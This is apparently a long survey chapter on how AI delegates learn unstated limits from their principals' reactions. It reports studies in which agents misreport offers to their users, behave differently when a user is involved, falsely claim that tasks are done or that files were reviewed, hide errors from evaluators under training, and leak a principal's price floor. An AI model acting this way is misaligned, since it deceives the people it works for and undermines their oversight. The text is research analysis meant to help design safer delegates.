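Thanks looks like better evidence than silence, because the principal has at least responded. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested what happens when an agent learns from such responses for weeks. The agent was a small language model (Qwen3, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters) that did 30 tasks a day, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge picked the attempts worth learning from, and the system used them overnight to retrain an add-on to the model called a LoRA adapter. Kongsilp ran 127 of these "lives", some a year long, and regularly tested the model on tasks it had never practiced.

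Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online store in which the model receives a request, searches and buys. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how well its purchases match the requests. An untrained model scored about 13. When the judge had access to the true outcome, the model reached 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, it averaged 55 on day 7 and 27 on day 14. Scores still fell when it also saw the user's words. In the year-long runs, that version peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5.

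Kongsilp therefore built a separate judge, a second small model that stayed fixed during a run. Its input included the request and the user's reaction, but never what the agent had done. Kongsilp made three versions, each meant to fix a weakness in the one before.

| Version | How it judges a reaction | Simulated user | Scores of the five runs on day 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scores approval, using one dataset's satisfaction labels | Plain: a stock sentence for each outcome, or silence | Four at 34–59, one at 6 |
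| 2 | Scores approval, using a larger model's labels, with hard cases such as sarcasm added | Realistic: includes vague replies and polite ways of giving up | Two at 55 and 57, three at 0–3 |
| 3 | Decides first whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores it only if so | Same realistic user | Four at 53–60, one at 0 |

The three runs that collapsed under version 2 each collapsed after a single night. In one case, a shopper asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the agent bought nothing. The shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. Version 2 gave this the top score with 92 percent confidence, and the model trained on the failed attempt. Each of the three runs trained on between one and three conversations that ended this way that night. The models then largely stopped buying, completing a purchase on 4 percent of test tasks, compared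 with 19 percent before any training.

On 2,622 recorded reactions, version 3 mistook 1.0 percent of polite complaints and farewells for success, compared with 15.8 percent for version 2. It also ignored silence and users who moved on without comment. As a result, it found only about two lessons a day, while the judge that knew the outcomes found 20. Over the next six weeks its four good runs fell to between 9 and 22, although at least 90 percent of their lessons were sound. Kongsilp doesn't know why. Too few lessons may be the cause, though the version 1 runs had even fewer and mostly kept their gains for two weeks.

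Interpreting reactions more accurately can't help when the user doesn't know what happened. Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the agent changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer never sees. Version 3 interpreted the customers' reactions correctly, but in 80 percent of the conversations it accepted as lessons, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights and replied "C'est parfait" even though the agent hadn't done so.

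The larger model's overall success rate fell from 23 to 4 percent over a month of lessons drawn from customers' reactions. Bad lessons explain only part of that drop, because the rate also fell, to 13 percent, when the judge knew the true outcomes. The difference was clearest on airline tasks, where success fell from 25 to 2 percent with lessons from reactions but rose from 28 to 35 percent with lessons from true outcomes.

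Across the 97 two-week WebShop runs that learned anything, the share of failures among a run's lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with its final score. As Kongsilp points out, this is partly circular, since a model that has already collapsed has only failures to learn from. The first night is a cleaner comparison because every run started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used one of the three reaction judges, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended with scores of 0–3. Of the remaining thirteen, twelve ended at 28 or higher, and the other, which never learned anything, ended at 6.

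These are very small models that learned little in WebShop beyond completing a purchase. A delegate built on a large model that keeps its lessons as written notes is unlikely to forget how to buy things because a user thanked it. Kongsilp also set the simulated realistic shopper to give up politely half the time when the agent bought nothing, so the experiment can't show how often real people do this. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, note that simulated users tend to be more cooperative than real ones, so real airline customers might thank an agent less readily.

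But real customers can't see the database either. Also, in the failures Kongsilp describes, the agent hadn't done the task, whereas a delegate that crosses a side constraint has often done what its principal asked. The principal sees that the keyboard has sold and has good reason to be grateful.

### How agents negotiate with the principal present

*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a principal who watches only a few deals can trust the rest to go the same way. Pairs of agents played seven bargaining games, such as agreeing on the price of a used bicycle. Eight models took part, with the same model on both sides of each game. In some runs, neither agent had a user, and each worked from a written description of what its side wanted. In others, one agent had a simulated user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra. This user talked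 with the agent privately before and during the bargaining and had to consent to the final deal, but couldn't see the agents' messages to each other. The comparison covers 11,200 runs.

Pan and colleagues also tested a user who answered every question with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you", and one who took part only at the start. A language model checked the transcripts for misconduct. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.84 out of 1 when compared with one human annotator's labels for 20 negotiations.

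| User | Payout compared with no user | Runs with misconduct toward the counterpart | Runs with misconduct toward the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.6% | Cannot occur |
| Passive | −0.3% | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| Active only at the start | +7.0% | 4.1% | 8.8% |
| Active throughout | +13.7% | 5.5% | 14.3% |

Most misconduct toward counterparts consisted of inaccurate statements about the negotiation. Misconduct toward users was mainly misreporting, such as telling the user that the counterpart had offered $52 when the offer was $48. The averages hide large differences between models. With an active user, Claude Haiku 4.5 mistreated its own user in half of its runs and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.6 percent. Negotiations with a user also ran longer, which accounts for about a third of the extra misconduct toward counterparts.

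Agents told their counterparts fewer falsehoods when there was no user. This doesn't show that unwatched agents are honest, because even an active user never saw the agents' messages in the main experiment, and agents without a user had nobody to misreport to. The results do show that a principal's involvement changes how his agent behaves, so if he sits in on three sales and finds nothing to object to, he has learned little about the agent's conduct in the forty he leaves alone.

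He also can't judge those forty by their prices. Misconduct had almost no correlation with payout, so a good result didn't show that an agent had behaved well. In the 2.6 percent of cases where an agent without a user misled its counterpart, there was nobody to object, so a delegate that learned from objections would have repeated the behavior.

In two further tests on four of the models, letting the user read the agents' messages didn't reduce misconduct toward the user (13.9 percent, compared with 13.4 without access), but removing the consent step cut it to 4.3 percent. Pan and colleagues link this drop to the fact that an agent has to describe the deal when it asks for consent. A principal's "yes" may therefore be based on a false description. The tests used simulated users in short games, and Pan and colleagues don't claim to know why the agents behaved this way.

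### Reporting the acts as well as the result

Before a delegate can learn from silence, its principal needs to know what it did. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets a standard for when an agent may act on an assumption, such as that a customer has only one reservation. The agent must have seen that the assumption holds, have an answer from the user that settles the question, or tell the user about the doubt while the act can still be undone. If the agent discloses the doubt in time and the user reads the message but says nothing, the user has knowingly let the act stand.

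Agents that act despite doubt often don't tell the user. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 older agents a tool for undoing their action. Agents that had been holding back then acted more often, but 11 of the 12 that acted despite doubt told the user in at most half of those cases. The newest models were far more careful in the study's other tests but did not take this one.

Most measurements of agents' ordinary reports come from programming, where complete logs exist. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared final reports with logs from 5,851 real coding sessions and found that the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. That figure alone isn't alarming, because nobody needs to hear about every file an agent opened. But the reports covered no larger a share of the actions in sessions that later needed human correction.

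Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, asked 4,799 questions about the state of 37 coding tasks. A language model answered 52.0 percent correctly when it had read only the agents' reports, and 92.7 percent when it had the full record. The agents themselves got 93.6 percent right when asked directly, but a principal can't ask about an address he doesn't know the delegate has sent. Adding a brief mention to a report produced no measurable gain, while adding supporting detail raised recovery by about 19 points over a mention alone. "Shared pickup details with the buyer" is only a mention, and Robb needs the detail in "Sent your home address to Usman."

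Reports can also be false. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9 percent of runs. In 59 to 96 percent of these incomplete runs, depending on the model, the agent claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tested agents on cancelling subscriptions on sites that put obstacles in the way. In 184 of the 440 failed attempts, the agent told the user that the subscription was cancelled. One very small model accounted for 108 of these. A user who believed such a report would keep paying and have no reason to complain.

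Training on silence could make this worse. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyzes agents that learn from people who see only part of what the agents do. In its examples, an evaluator reads a log of the agent's commands, and training can favor hiding errors from the log. If the evaluator is suspicious by default, training can also favor filling the log with needless detail to prove success. Similarly, a delegate that counted every deal met with silence as a success would gain by reporting less. To guard against this, the software around the model can compile the list of acts from its own log instead of relying on the model's account.

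### The burden of reading

Complete reports take time to read, and people stop reading them. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions proposed by an agent. Half of the proposals violated the user's instructions. Participants approved 55.0 percent of these violations with a conventional prompt and 32.5 percent with a full chronological log and the original instructions. With the log and instructions, however, the median decision took 38.6 seconds instead of 16.3, and participants reported a much heavier workload.

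A fourth display contained the same facts as the log and added a sentence on what the action and the earlier steps would do together. With this display, participants approved 24.2 percent of the bad proposals in a median of 33.2 seconds. The improvement over the log could be due to chance, since the 95 percent interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The gain from giving people the facts is much larger. Clearer presentation also risks making people more confident without making them meaningfully more accurate. This happened in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), although the new display did help people find an agent's errors faster.

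How much a principal is asked to review matters at least as much as how it is laid out. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of requests for permission but reject 39 percent of the agent's plans. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, each saw one plainly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. The testers stopped about 17 percent of these commands when they appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when they appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing most such requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The difference between permissions and plans still suggests that people push back when they get one substantial thing to judge, which is useful to anyone designing a delegate's reports.

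A delegate should therefore send a short report for each deal and leave routine messages in a log. It can't list only the acts that crossed a limit, because it doesn't know the unstated limits, but it can report the kinds of act that people often mind. For Robb's keyboard, a four-line report might give the accepted and asking prices and say that the delegate sent Usman Robb's home address, agreed to a pickup that evening, and told Usman "I'm here" without checking. The delegate needs to tell Robb about the address as soon as it sends the message, while he can still call off the visit.

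The delegate also has to record whether the principal opened the report. If he didn't, his silence leaves the illustrative 0.3 probability of a limit on sharing the address unchanged. If he read the line about the address and said nothing, the probability falls toward 0.05, provided he usually complains when he objects. If he replied "Thanks, great price!", the delegate wouldn't know whether he had read past the first line. It would do better to ask him before sending the address to another buyer.

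## Turning an objection into a rule the delegate follows

Suppose Robb's objection has made clear that Muse must ask him before giving anyone his address. Muse still has to keep that rule and follow it when the next buyer writes. Developers can arrange this in two main ways. They can fit a numerical penalty to the principal's verdicts on finished deals and have the delegate keep that penalty low. Or they can leave the model unchanged, save the rule in words, and give it to the delegate before later deals.

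### A cost fitted to finished deals

A policy, written π, is the delegate's way of choosing an act *a* in each state *s* of a deal, where the state covers everything that has happened so far. Each act brings a reward *r*(*s*, *a*), such as a better price, and a cost *c*(*s*, *a*). The delegate looks for the policy that solves this problem:

maximize E[Σ *r*(*s*, *a*)] subject to E[Σ *c*(*s*, *a*)] ≤ δ

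The sums run over the steps of a deal, E is the average over the ways the deal could go, and δ is the highest average total of *c* the principal will tolerate. If *c* is 1 for an act that violates a side constraint and 0 otherwise, δ caps the average number of violations per deal. Setting δ to 0.01 allows, on average, one violation per hundred deals.

For a side constraint, the bound δ must be 0. Any higher bound allows some violations, and the policy with the highest reward will commit them where they gain the most, for instance with the buyers who offer the most extra for the address. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses a stricter form, in which the delegate has to stay within the limit at every step with probability 1. The training method can still let the delegate trade violations for reward.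 In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) trained simulated cars to respect a constraint by subtracting a large penalty from the reward each time a car violated it. This works as long as the reward from a violation stays well below the penalty.

To learn *c* from objections, the principal labels each finished deal "violated" or "acceptable". Let *x* describe a deal by features such as whether the delegate sent the address and whether the seller had approved the buyer. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no labels, gives each kind of deal a score *f*(*x*), where

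P(violated | *x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*(*x*)))

and adjusts the scores until they make the actual labels as probable as possible. With enough deals, *f*(*x*) approaches the logarithm of the number of violated deals of that kind divided by the number of acceptable ones.

In an invented example, a seller objects to 8 of 10 deals in which the delegate sent his address before he had approved the buyer, and to 1 of 20 deals in which it waited for his approval. The scores are ln(8/2) = 1.39 and ln(1/19) = −2.94, which correspond to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.05. If the developer sets *c* to 1 for any kind of deal with more than a 10 percent chance of a violation, the delegate will wait for approval from then on.

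But ten strangers received the address before the delegate had that estimate. The "acceptable" labels are also doubtful if the delegate inferred them from the principal's silence, and a label on a whole deal doesn't show which act earned it. A company with a million customers could average over these errors, but one person selling a keyboard doesn't have enough deals to do that and wouldn't want to make more.

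The delegate could instead study sales that the principal handled himself. Researchers call this inverse constraint learning because it infers limits from good conduct. Zhang and colleagues use a learned model of the environment to generate behavior close to the expert's that would have earned more reward. If the expert passed up the extra reward, a limit may have been the reason. For example, a seller may have had such a limit if he always agreed on a price before giving his address, even though giving it earlier would have sold things faster. The method needs no violations, but it assumes that the expert pursued the reward about as well as he could. A seller who never thought of giving his address early would leave the same record without having such a limit. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, whose goals are much easier to write down than a seller's.

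Learning from good conduct has a further problem, which Qadri and colleagues proved and then demonstrated in simulation. A learner watching a driver cross a forest without hitting a tree should infer that the places where trees stand are off limits. But a good driver also never enters the zone in front of each tree where a car at speed can no longer brake or turn in time, so the learner may infer that this zone is off limits too.

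Let *F* be the states in which the failure has already happened, and *B* the larger set of states from which it is unavoidable, which control engineers call a backward reachable tube. A driver who must stay out of *F* makes the same choices as one who must stay out of *B*, because *F* lies inside *B* and entering *B* always leads into *F*. An observer therefore can't tell from safe driving which of the two sets the driver had in mind.

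The proof then uses a classifier that compares the driver with a learner that has the same goal but no constraint. The classifier's best score for a state is the logarithm of the ratio of the learner's visit frequency to the driver's. The driver never visits *B*, so the score there is infinite. Outside *B* the score is finite if her trips cover every safe state. The inferred constraint is therefore *B*, the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, rather than *F*.

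This hurts transfer because *B* depends on what the vehicle can do. Qadri and colleagues simulated cars steering around a round obstacle on about 200 routes. An agile car had more than twice the range of speed and turning control of a sluggish one, and the constraint learned from the sluggish car covered a larger area. Giving the agile car's constraint to the sluggish car does little harm, because that constraint is close to the obstacle. Giving the sluggish car's constraint to the agile car makes it avoid places it could easily steer out of.

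A delegate that moves between marketplaces could become too cautious in the same way. Suppose a seller objects only to strangers arriving while he is out. On a site where buyers can come as soon as they have the address, he avoids sending it in the daytime. A delegate that learned from his sales would infer that it must never send the address in the daytime. On another site, which withholds the address until the seller confirms an hour, following that rule would lose him buyers without preventing any unwanted visits. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints under several sets of conditions and forbidding only what is ruled out under every set.

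A seller who objects, "He turned up while I was out!" names the failure, so the delegate doesn't have to guess it from what the seller avoids. This advantage is lost if the delegate only labels the whole deal "violated", because every step that led to the visit then gets the same label.

### From a complaint to a rule with a check

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes software that turns a user's corrections into written rules without changing the model. The software is built for coding agents, but its steps would also suit Robb's order about pickups.

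TellOnce first has a language model read each new message without its context and decide whether it might contain a lasting lesson, answering yes when in doubt. The system then reads the recent conversation to find out what the message refers to. It notes what the user rejects, what he still accepts and how he seems to want the agent to behave in future, and supports each point with an exact quotation from him.

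The system next decides whether to change the stored rule, as with "from now on, be more detailed," or only the current task, as with "be detailed this time." A single complaint can create a rule. If the meaning or scope is unclear, the system looks up to five earlier passages from the same session and tries once more. If that fails, it saves no rule.

A saved rule includes a behavior, its scope, its conditions and its exceptions. For Robb, the behavior would be to get his approval before agreeing to a pickup, and the condition would be that a buyer wants to collect something in person. He mentioned no exceptions, so the rule would have none. It's unclear from what he said whether the scope is this keyboard or everything he sells.

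TellOnce then compares the new rule with the ones it already has. It can keep, revise or replace an old rule, or add a new one, but it removes a requirement only if the user explicitly takes it back. If Robb later said that Saturday pickups were fine, the system should attach that exception to the existing rule, because two contradictory notes would leave the agent to choose between them.

TellOnce then compiles the rule, which means preparing a way to check whether the agent has followed it. An ordinary program can check a few simple rules, such as a word limit. For a rule about pickups, TellOnce would write instructions for a language model to do the checking. The instructions would state when the rule applies, what counts as a violation and what evidence the checker needs. If TellOnce can't produce a reliable check, it still shows the agent the rule as guidance. It sets aside any rule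 whose meaning is still ambiguous.

Before using a check, TellOnce tests it on three to nine invented cases, which include violations, proper conduct and situations the rule doesn't cover. A separate model call labels the cases without access to the intended answers, and then the check runs on all of them. Any disagreement sends the check back for revision, up to three times.

In later tasks, the system picks the rules that apply and gives them to the agent. It can run checks before an action, after the agent produces a file, and before the agent delivers its reply. If a check finds a violation, the system can block the action or ask the agent to revise its work. It asks for at most three revisions per user message, then records any violations that remain.

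Several of these choices suit programming better than bargaining:

- Only a check before the action can protect an address. The version that Zhou and colleagues used in their experiments has such a check, but the plugins they released for three coding agents run their checks after a tool call or at the end of a reply. By then the buyer would have the message.
- A check that lacks evidence returns "unknown", which doesn't block anything. If the checker couldn't see whether Robb had approved a buyer, the pickup would go ahead. For a limit like his, "unknown" should make the delegate stop and ask.
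- The system prepares new rules in the background and applies them from a later turn. A second buyer who wrote in the meantime could still get the address.

### Recalling a correction and obeying it

A delegate can break a rule even when it has been given the right one. Zhou and colleagues measured how often this happens, using 32 long transcripts of one person's work with coding agents. They found 142 cases in which a correction from the user could be matched to agent conduct that violated it. They turned some of these cases into 19 new tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent had removed its temporary files. They built the stored lessons from only the remaining 123 cases. Six models then attempted the tasks.

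| What the agent had besides the task | Checks it passed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| The rules relevant to the task, in words | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules, in words | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules in compiled form, with checks during the work | 70.1% |

Agents failed nearly half of the checks even when they could see every rule. Giving them only the relevant rules made no difference, so distraction by irrelevant ones wasn't the cause. In the failures Zhou and colleagues examined, an agent often acknowledged the correction, or even repeated the rule in its plan, and then delivered work that broke it. In other cases, the agent treated the preference as less important than finishing the task.

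The form of the stored lesson may also matter. After a complaint about leftover debugging files, a Mem0 entry records that the user prefers the agent to clean them up. The TellOnce rule also has the checker inspect the workspace for such files before the agent finishes. The diagnostic can't show how much of the gain from 54.0 to 70.1 percent came from this more exact wording and how much came from having a checker. It also covers only one user, and even the best condition left about 30 percent of checks unmet.

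In the main tests, three models learned from three simulated users and then worked on new tasks without further corrections. The two benchmarks were ClawArena, which puts agents in situations where the information keeps changing, and a set of travel-planning tasks from MemoryArena. The figures are the share of rounds or questions in which the agent broke at least one preference that applied. PGMem was the best of the competing memory systems.

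| Benchmark and model | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 73.6% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 81.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.1% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 36.5% | 13.6% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 15.6% | 12.6% |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 32.7% | 14.5% |

TellOnce had the fewest violations in every row, and its task scores stayed within about 1.6 points of the best alternative. A 13 percent violation rate might satisfy a user who cares about the layout of an itinerary, but a seller would probably stop using a delegate that still crossed one of his limits in one of every eight deals after he had corrected it.

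When agents received the same relevant rules as text, without checks, their violation rates on ClawArena were 49.8, 55.5 and 84.7 percent for the three models, about 15 or 16 points higher than with the full system. On the travel tasks, adding the checks improved results by at most 2.7 points, so the written rules accounted for most of the improvement there. Zhou and colleagues don't explain why the two benchmarks differ. A developer therefore can't assume that a delegate will rarely need checks, and has to measure its violations in the kind of deal it will handle.

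### What other memory systems store

Many objections don't state a rule. *LiveAsset* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 331 messages in which programmers corrected a coding agent or clarified what they wanted. In 135 of them, the user pointed out a problem without saying what the result should be. TellOnce has to find its rule in the user's own words, and it discards a correction it can't interpret. Three other systems handle vague corrections differently.

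| System | What it stores | When it asks the user |
|---|---|---|
| TellOnce | Rules with scope, conditions, exceptions and, where possible, a check | It has no step for asking |
| PAHF | Short notes about each user | Before acting, if the request is ambiguous and no note settles it |
| LiveAsset | The reason behind a correction, requirements it can check, and related facts | It has no step for asking |
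| HabitusMem | Claims about the user, each with evidence, scope and status | It has no step for asking |

In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (PAHF), Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) designed an agent to ask a question before acting when it is unsure, and to rewrite its notes when the user corrects it afterwards. They tested it on simulated shoppers whose tastes changed partway through. The agent chose one of three products or none, and a single unacceptable feature ruled a product out, much as a side constraint would.

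After the change, an agent with no memory chose correctly in 27.0 percent of cases. An agent that could only ask beforehand reached 56.0 percent, one that learned only from corrections reached 66.9 percent, and the full system reached 70.3 percent. The agent that could only ask did worse than the last two because it stopped asking once it had confident notes, even outdated ones, so asking in advance can't replace objections.

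Liang and colleagues also prove a bound on the number of mistakes. Suppose the user's preferences change *K* times over *T* tasks, a fraction γ of the tasks are ambiguous, and the agent asks *k* questions with *m* possible answers before each ambiguous task. If each answer narrows the possibilities evenly, the expected number of mistakes grows no faster than *K* + γ*T*/*m*^*k*. With 1,000 tasks, 180 of them ambiguous, two changes of preference, and two questions with three possible answers each, this gives 2 + 180/9 = 22 mistakes, ignoring constant factors.

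The *K* in this bound depends on a single correction showing the agent the right action. A bare "never do that again" doesn't show the right action, so a delegate might need several mistakes to learn one limit. The proof also counts every mistake equally, so sending out an address counts the same as buying the wrong brand of batteries.

LiveAsset deals with vague corrections by comparing the agent's work before and after each one. If the user complained about one draft and accepted the next, the changes suggest what the user wanted. The system stores its explanation of the user's reason with the requirement, and later uses it to judge whether the requirement applies. This approach suits work that the agent can redo, but after Robb's complaint there was no second version of the sale to compare.

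In a test that repeated earlier requests for food orders, in-store services and travel bookings, agents using GPT-6 Luna met 90 percent of the requirements that users had revealed the first time. They met 73 percent with TellOnce and 79 percent with the full record of the earlier conversations. On new tasks in another benchmark, the full record did better than LiveAsset with one of the two models tested (0.957 against 0.866). Condensing a conversation into lessons can therefore lose useful information.

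Liu and colleagues also counted the research and reporting runs that passed a system's own checks without meeting every requirement. With GPT-6 Luna, there were 19 such runs out of 40 for TellOnce and 4 out of 40 for LiveAsset. They were comparing their own system with a rival's, using simulated users. Even so, a developer can't take a passed check as proof that the delegate obeyed. LiveAsset's checker also examines the work only after the agent's tool calls have taken effect, which would be too late to stop a message to a buyer.

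*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats memory as a set of beliefs about the user. Each record states a claim, the evidence for it, where it applies and whether it is active, replaced or withdrawn. In the paper's example, a user who has repeatedly rejected one brand of wine asks for a bottle without naming a brand. Agents with ordinary memories ordered the wrong wine or none, while the agent with HabitusMem avoided the rejected brand.

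A small language model writes these records from scratch for each request, using the conversation log. The log may be too long for the model's input, and in the tests on ordering and booking the system kept only the beginning and the most recent part of the log. An objection made in the middle could be lost, so a developer would need to store side constraints somewhere they can't be cut.

On those tests, one agent with HabitusMem completed 13.1 percent of tasks correctly in all four attempts, about the same as with the full history (13.0 percent). The same agent completed 17.3 percent when the researchers trained the system to write plain bullet points without evidence, scope or status, though the extra labels improved its answers to questions by a point or two. Lu and colleagues say that the system still has trouble with withdrawn preferences and with exact requirements for an order, both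 of which a delegate would need to handle.

### Limits that appear during the task

In the experiments above, the agent learned from corrections and then faced a later task. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can adjust within a single task. Its 307 household problems contain an average of about 20 hidden practical limits and 22 hidden user limits each. For example, someone who wants the wrinkles out of a suit might have no iron and dislike anything that produces high heat. The agent learns of a limit only when it proposes a plan that breaks it, and must then propose another.

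The best of ten models, OpenAI's GPT-5, succeeded on 67.75 percent of the problems. Newer, stronger models would probably score higher, but the kinds of failure are still informative. Across the ten models, agents broke user limits already revealed to them an average of 0.5 times per problem, compared with 0.3 times for practical limits. About 18 percent of the problems ended early because the agent went two turns in a row without running into a new limit, while its plans still broke old ones.

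Showing the agent a list of every disclosed limit at each turn typically raised the share of plans that respected them all by 5 to 15 percentage points. But the share of problems it solved rose by less than 3 points in three of the four models tested, because a plan can respect every limit and still fail at the task, such as removing the wrinkles. In another test, agents that received comments on the quality of their plans, such as whether a plan would work, solved somewhat more problems, but the share of plans that respected all the limits fell by about 20 points in two models and 40 in the other two. Similarly, a principal who complains about a low price could get a delegate that bargains harder but stops applying what he told it about his address.

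Across the ten models, the more accurate ones tended to break more user limits per turn, with a correlation of 0.92. Trying many plans is a sensible way to find hidden limits when a plan is only a proposal and breaking a limit does no harm. A delegate dealing with real buyers would have to test its plans in private, for instance by showing the principal a draft message before sending it.

None of these tests includes a counterpart who gains when the delegate forgets a limit. The TellOnce diagnostic covers coding, AdaPlanBench covers household planning, and the shopping and booking tests involve choosing for a user without haggling. Their violation rates may underestimate violations in bargaining, where a buyer pushes against the limit, or overestimate them, since a delegate selling one item may have far fewer rules to track.

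*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests bargaining with SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a benchmark in which agents negotiate refunds, bills, rents and private sales for a simulated principal. The principal gives the agent a level at which it may accept an offer without asking, a range in which it must ask first, and a floor it must never go below. In 30 percent of the situations, the principal tightens the floor at the third turn.

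Across 17 open-weight models, 13 percent of the agreements reached after that change satisfied the old floor but not the new one, and about 2 percent satisfied neither. The principal had stated the new limit plainly a few turns earlier in the same conversation. Because the principal gave an instruction during the deal rather than an objection afterward, the agents had an easier job than Muse had with Robb's order. The models were fairly small and answered with little or no reasoning, and the benchmark included none of the leading commercial models, so its rates are a poor guide to what a current commercial delegate would do.

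Liu also tried three remedies on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. Adding a checklist of duties to the agent's instructions didn't significantly change how often the agent got the right outcome without breaching a duty. Stricter instructions reduced breaches but also lowered the share of cases that ended in a deal from 59 to 26 percent. A guard written in ordinary code, which blocked any binding step the principal hadn't authorized, removed nearly all unauthorized agreements.

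The guard did not read the agent's messages to the counterpart, so it did nothing to stop the agent from disclosing information in them. The 17 models revealed the principal's floor in 2 to 80 percent of negotiations, depending on the model. In one case, an agent told an internet provider that its client needed at least $145, and the provider paid exactly $145.

A delegate could divide the work the same way. Code can compare an offer with a price floor, or refuse to confirm a pickup until the seller has pressed a button, and it will do so every time, regardless of what the model remembers. Code can also search outgoing messages for the text of Robb's address, but it would miss "the brick building across from the library". Catching that requires a language model to check the messages, and it will sometimes be wrong.

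## How far a single objection should reach

A delegate can remember an objection exactly and still not know which later cases it covers. The objection "You gave that man my address!" is about one man, one address and one Saturday evening. That combination won't come up again, so a delegate that took the words literally would have learned nothing it could use. This is undergeneralization, which means failing to apply a lesson inside its scope. A delegate that took the words as broadly as possible might refuse to tell a courier where to collect a parcel. Applying a lesson outside its scope in this way is called overgeneralization.

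### Directions in which a limit can widen

Robb's complaint about the address could extend in at least six directions.

| Direction | What happened in the keyboard sale | A later case the limit might cover |
|---|---|---|
| Other buyers | Usman got the address | Another stranger asks for it the next day |
| Other kinds of counterpart | Usman was a private buyer | A friend, a courier, a repair firm or a buyer's AI agent asks |
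| Other information | Muse sent the home address | A buyer wants Robb's phone number, or asks when he is usually in |
| Other stakes | The item was a cheap keyboard | A buyer wants to inspect a $2,000 camera before paying |
| Other channels | Muse wrote in the Marketplace chat | The address appears on a shipping label or in an email signature |
| Later times | It was one evening in September | A buyer asks the following spring |

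A limit can be wide in one direction and narrow in another. A seller may want no stranger ever to have his address but not care who has his phone number. If each of the six directions were either wide or narrow, the objection would have 2^6 = 64 possible readings, all consistent with the incident with Usman. The real number is larger, since the seller may feel differently about friends, couriers, firms and AI agents.

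### Generalizing from one example

Psychologists have studied this problem with simpler material. They teach someone that one thing, such as a berry of a certain color, has some consequence, then measure how strongly the person expects the same consequence from other things. *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* (Shepard and Kannappan, 1990) restates Roger Shepard's 1987 law that this expectation falls off roughly exponentially with how different the two things seem to people. If the expectation halves over one step of difference, it halves again over the next step of the same size.

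Shepard derived the law by assuming that the first example lies in a region of things with the same consequence, and that the learner doesn't know the region's location, size or shape. Something very similar to the example lies in most of the regions that could contain the example, while something very different lies in few of them. On this account, people who generalize from one thing to another can tell the two apart and are judging whether both belong to the same region. Likewise, the delegate knows that the next buyer isn't Usman, and has to judge whether the seller's limit applies to both.

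Distance works reasonably well for stakes and for time, but a courier isn't any particular number of steps away from a buyer. Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, credit the psychologists Tenenbaum and Griffiths with extending Shepard's analysis to cases like this, where the possible regions can be any sets at all. Let *h* be a possible limit, meaning the set of people it covers. Let *x* be the person in the objection and *y* the next person who asks. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible limit:

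P(*h* | *x*) = P(*x* | *h*) × P(*h*) / Σ P(*x* | *h*′) × P(*h*′)

The sum runs over all possible limits *h*′. To find the chance that the limit covers *y*, the delegate adds up P(*h* | *x*) for every *h* that includes *y*.

P(*x* | *h*) depends on how the example came about. If the example merely occurred, which researchers call weak sampling, P(*x* | *h*) is the same for every limit that includes *x* and 0 for the rest. If someone drew it at random from the cases the limit covers, called strong sampling, P(*x* | *h*) is 1/|*h*|, where |*h*| is the number of cases covered. Among the limits that include *x*, those covering fewer cases then become more probable relative to those covering more. A good teacher's examples resemble strong sampling because the teacher looks for cases that fall under the rule.

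In an example with invented numbers, 60 people will want a seller's address over the next year. Fifty are strangers who hope to buy something, including the one the seller complained about, and the other ten are people such as friends and couriers. Before the objection, the delegate considers three possible limits.

| The limit covers | Prior | People covered | Probability if the example merely occurred | Probability if someone drew it from the limit's own cases |
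|---|---|---|---|---|
| This buyer only | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| All strangers | 0.5 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Everyone | 0.3 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

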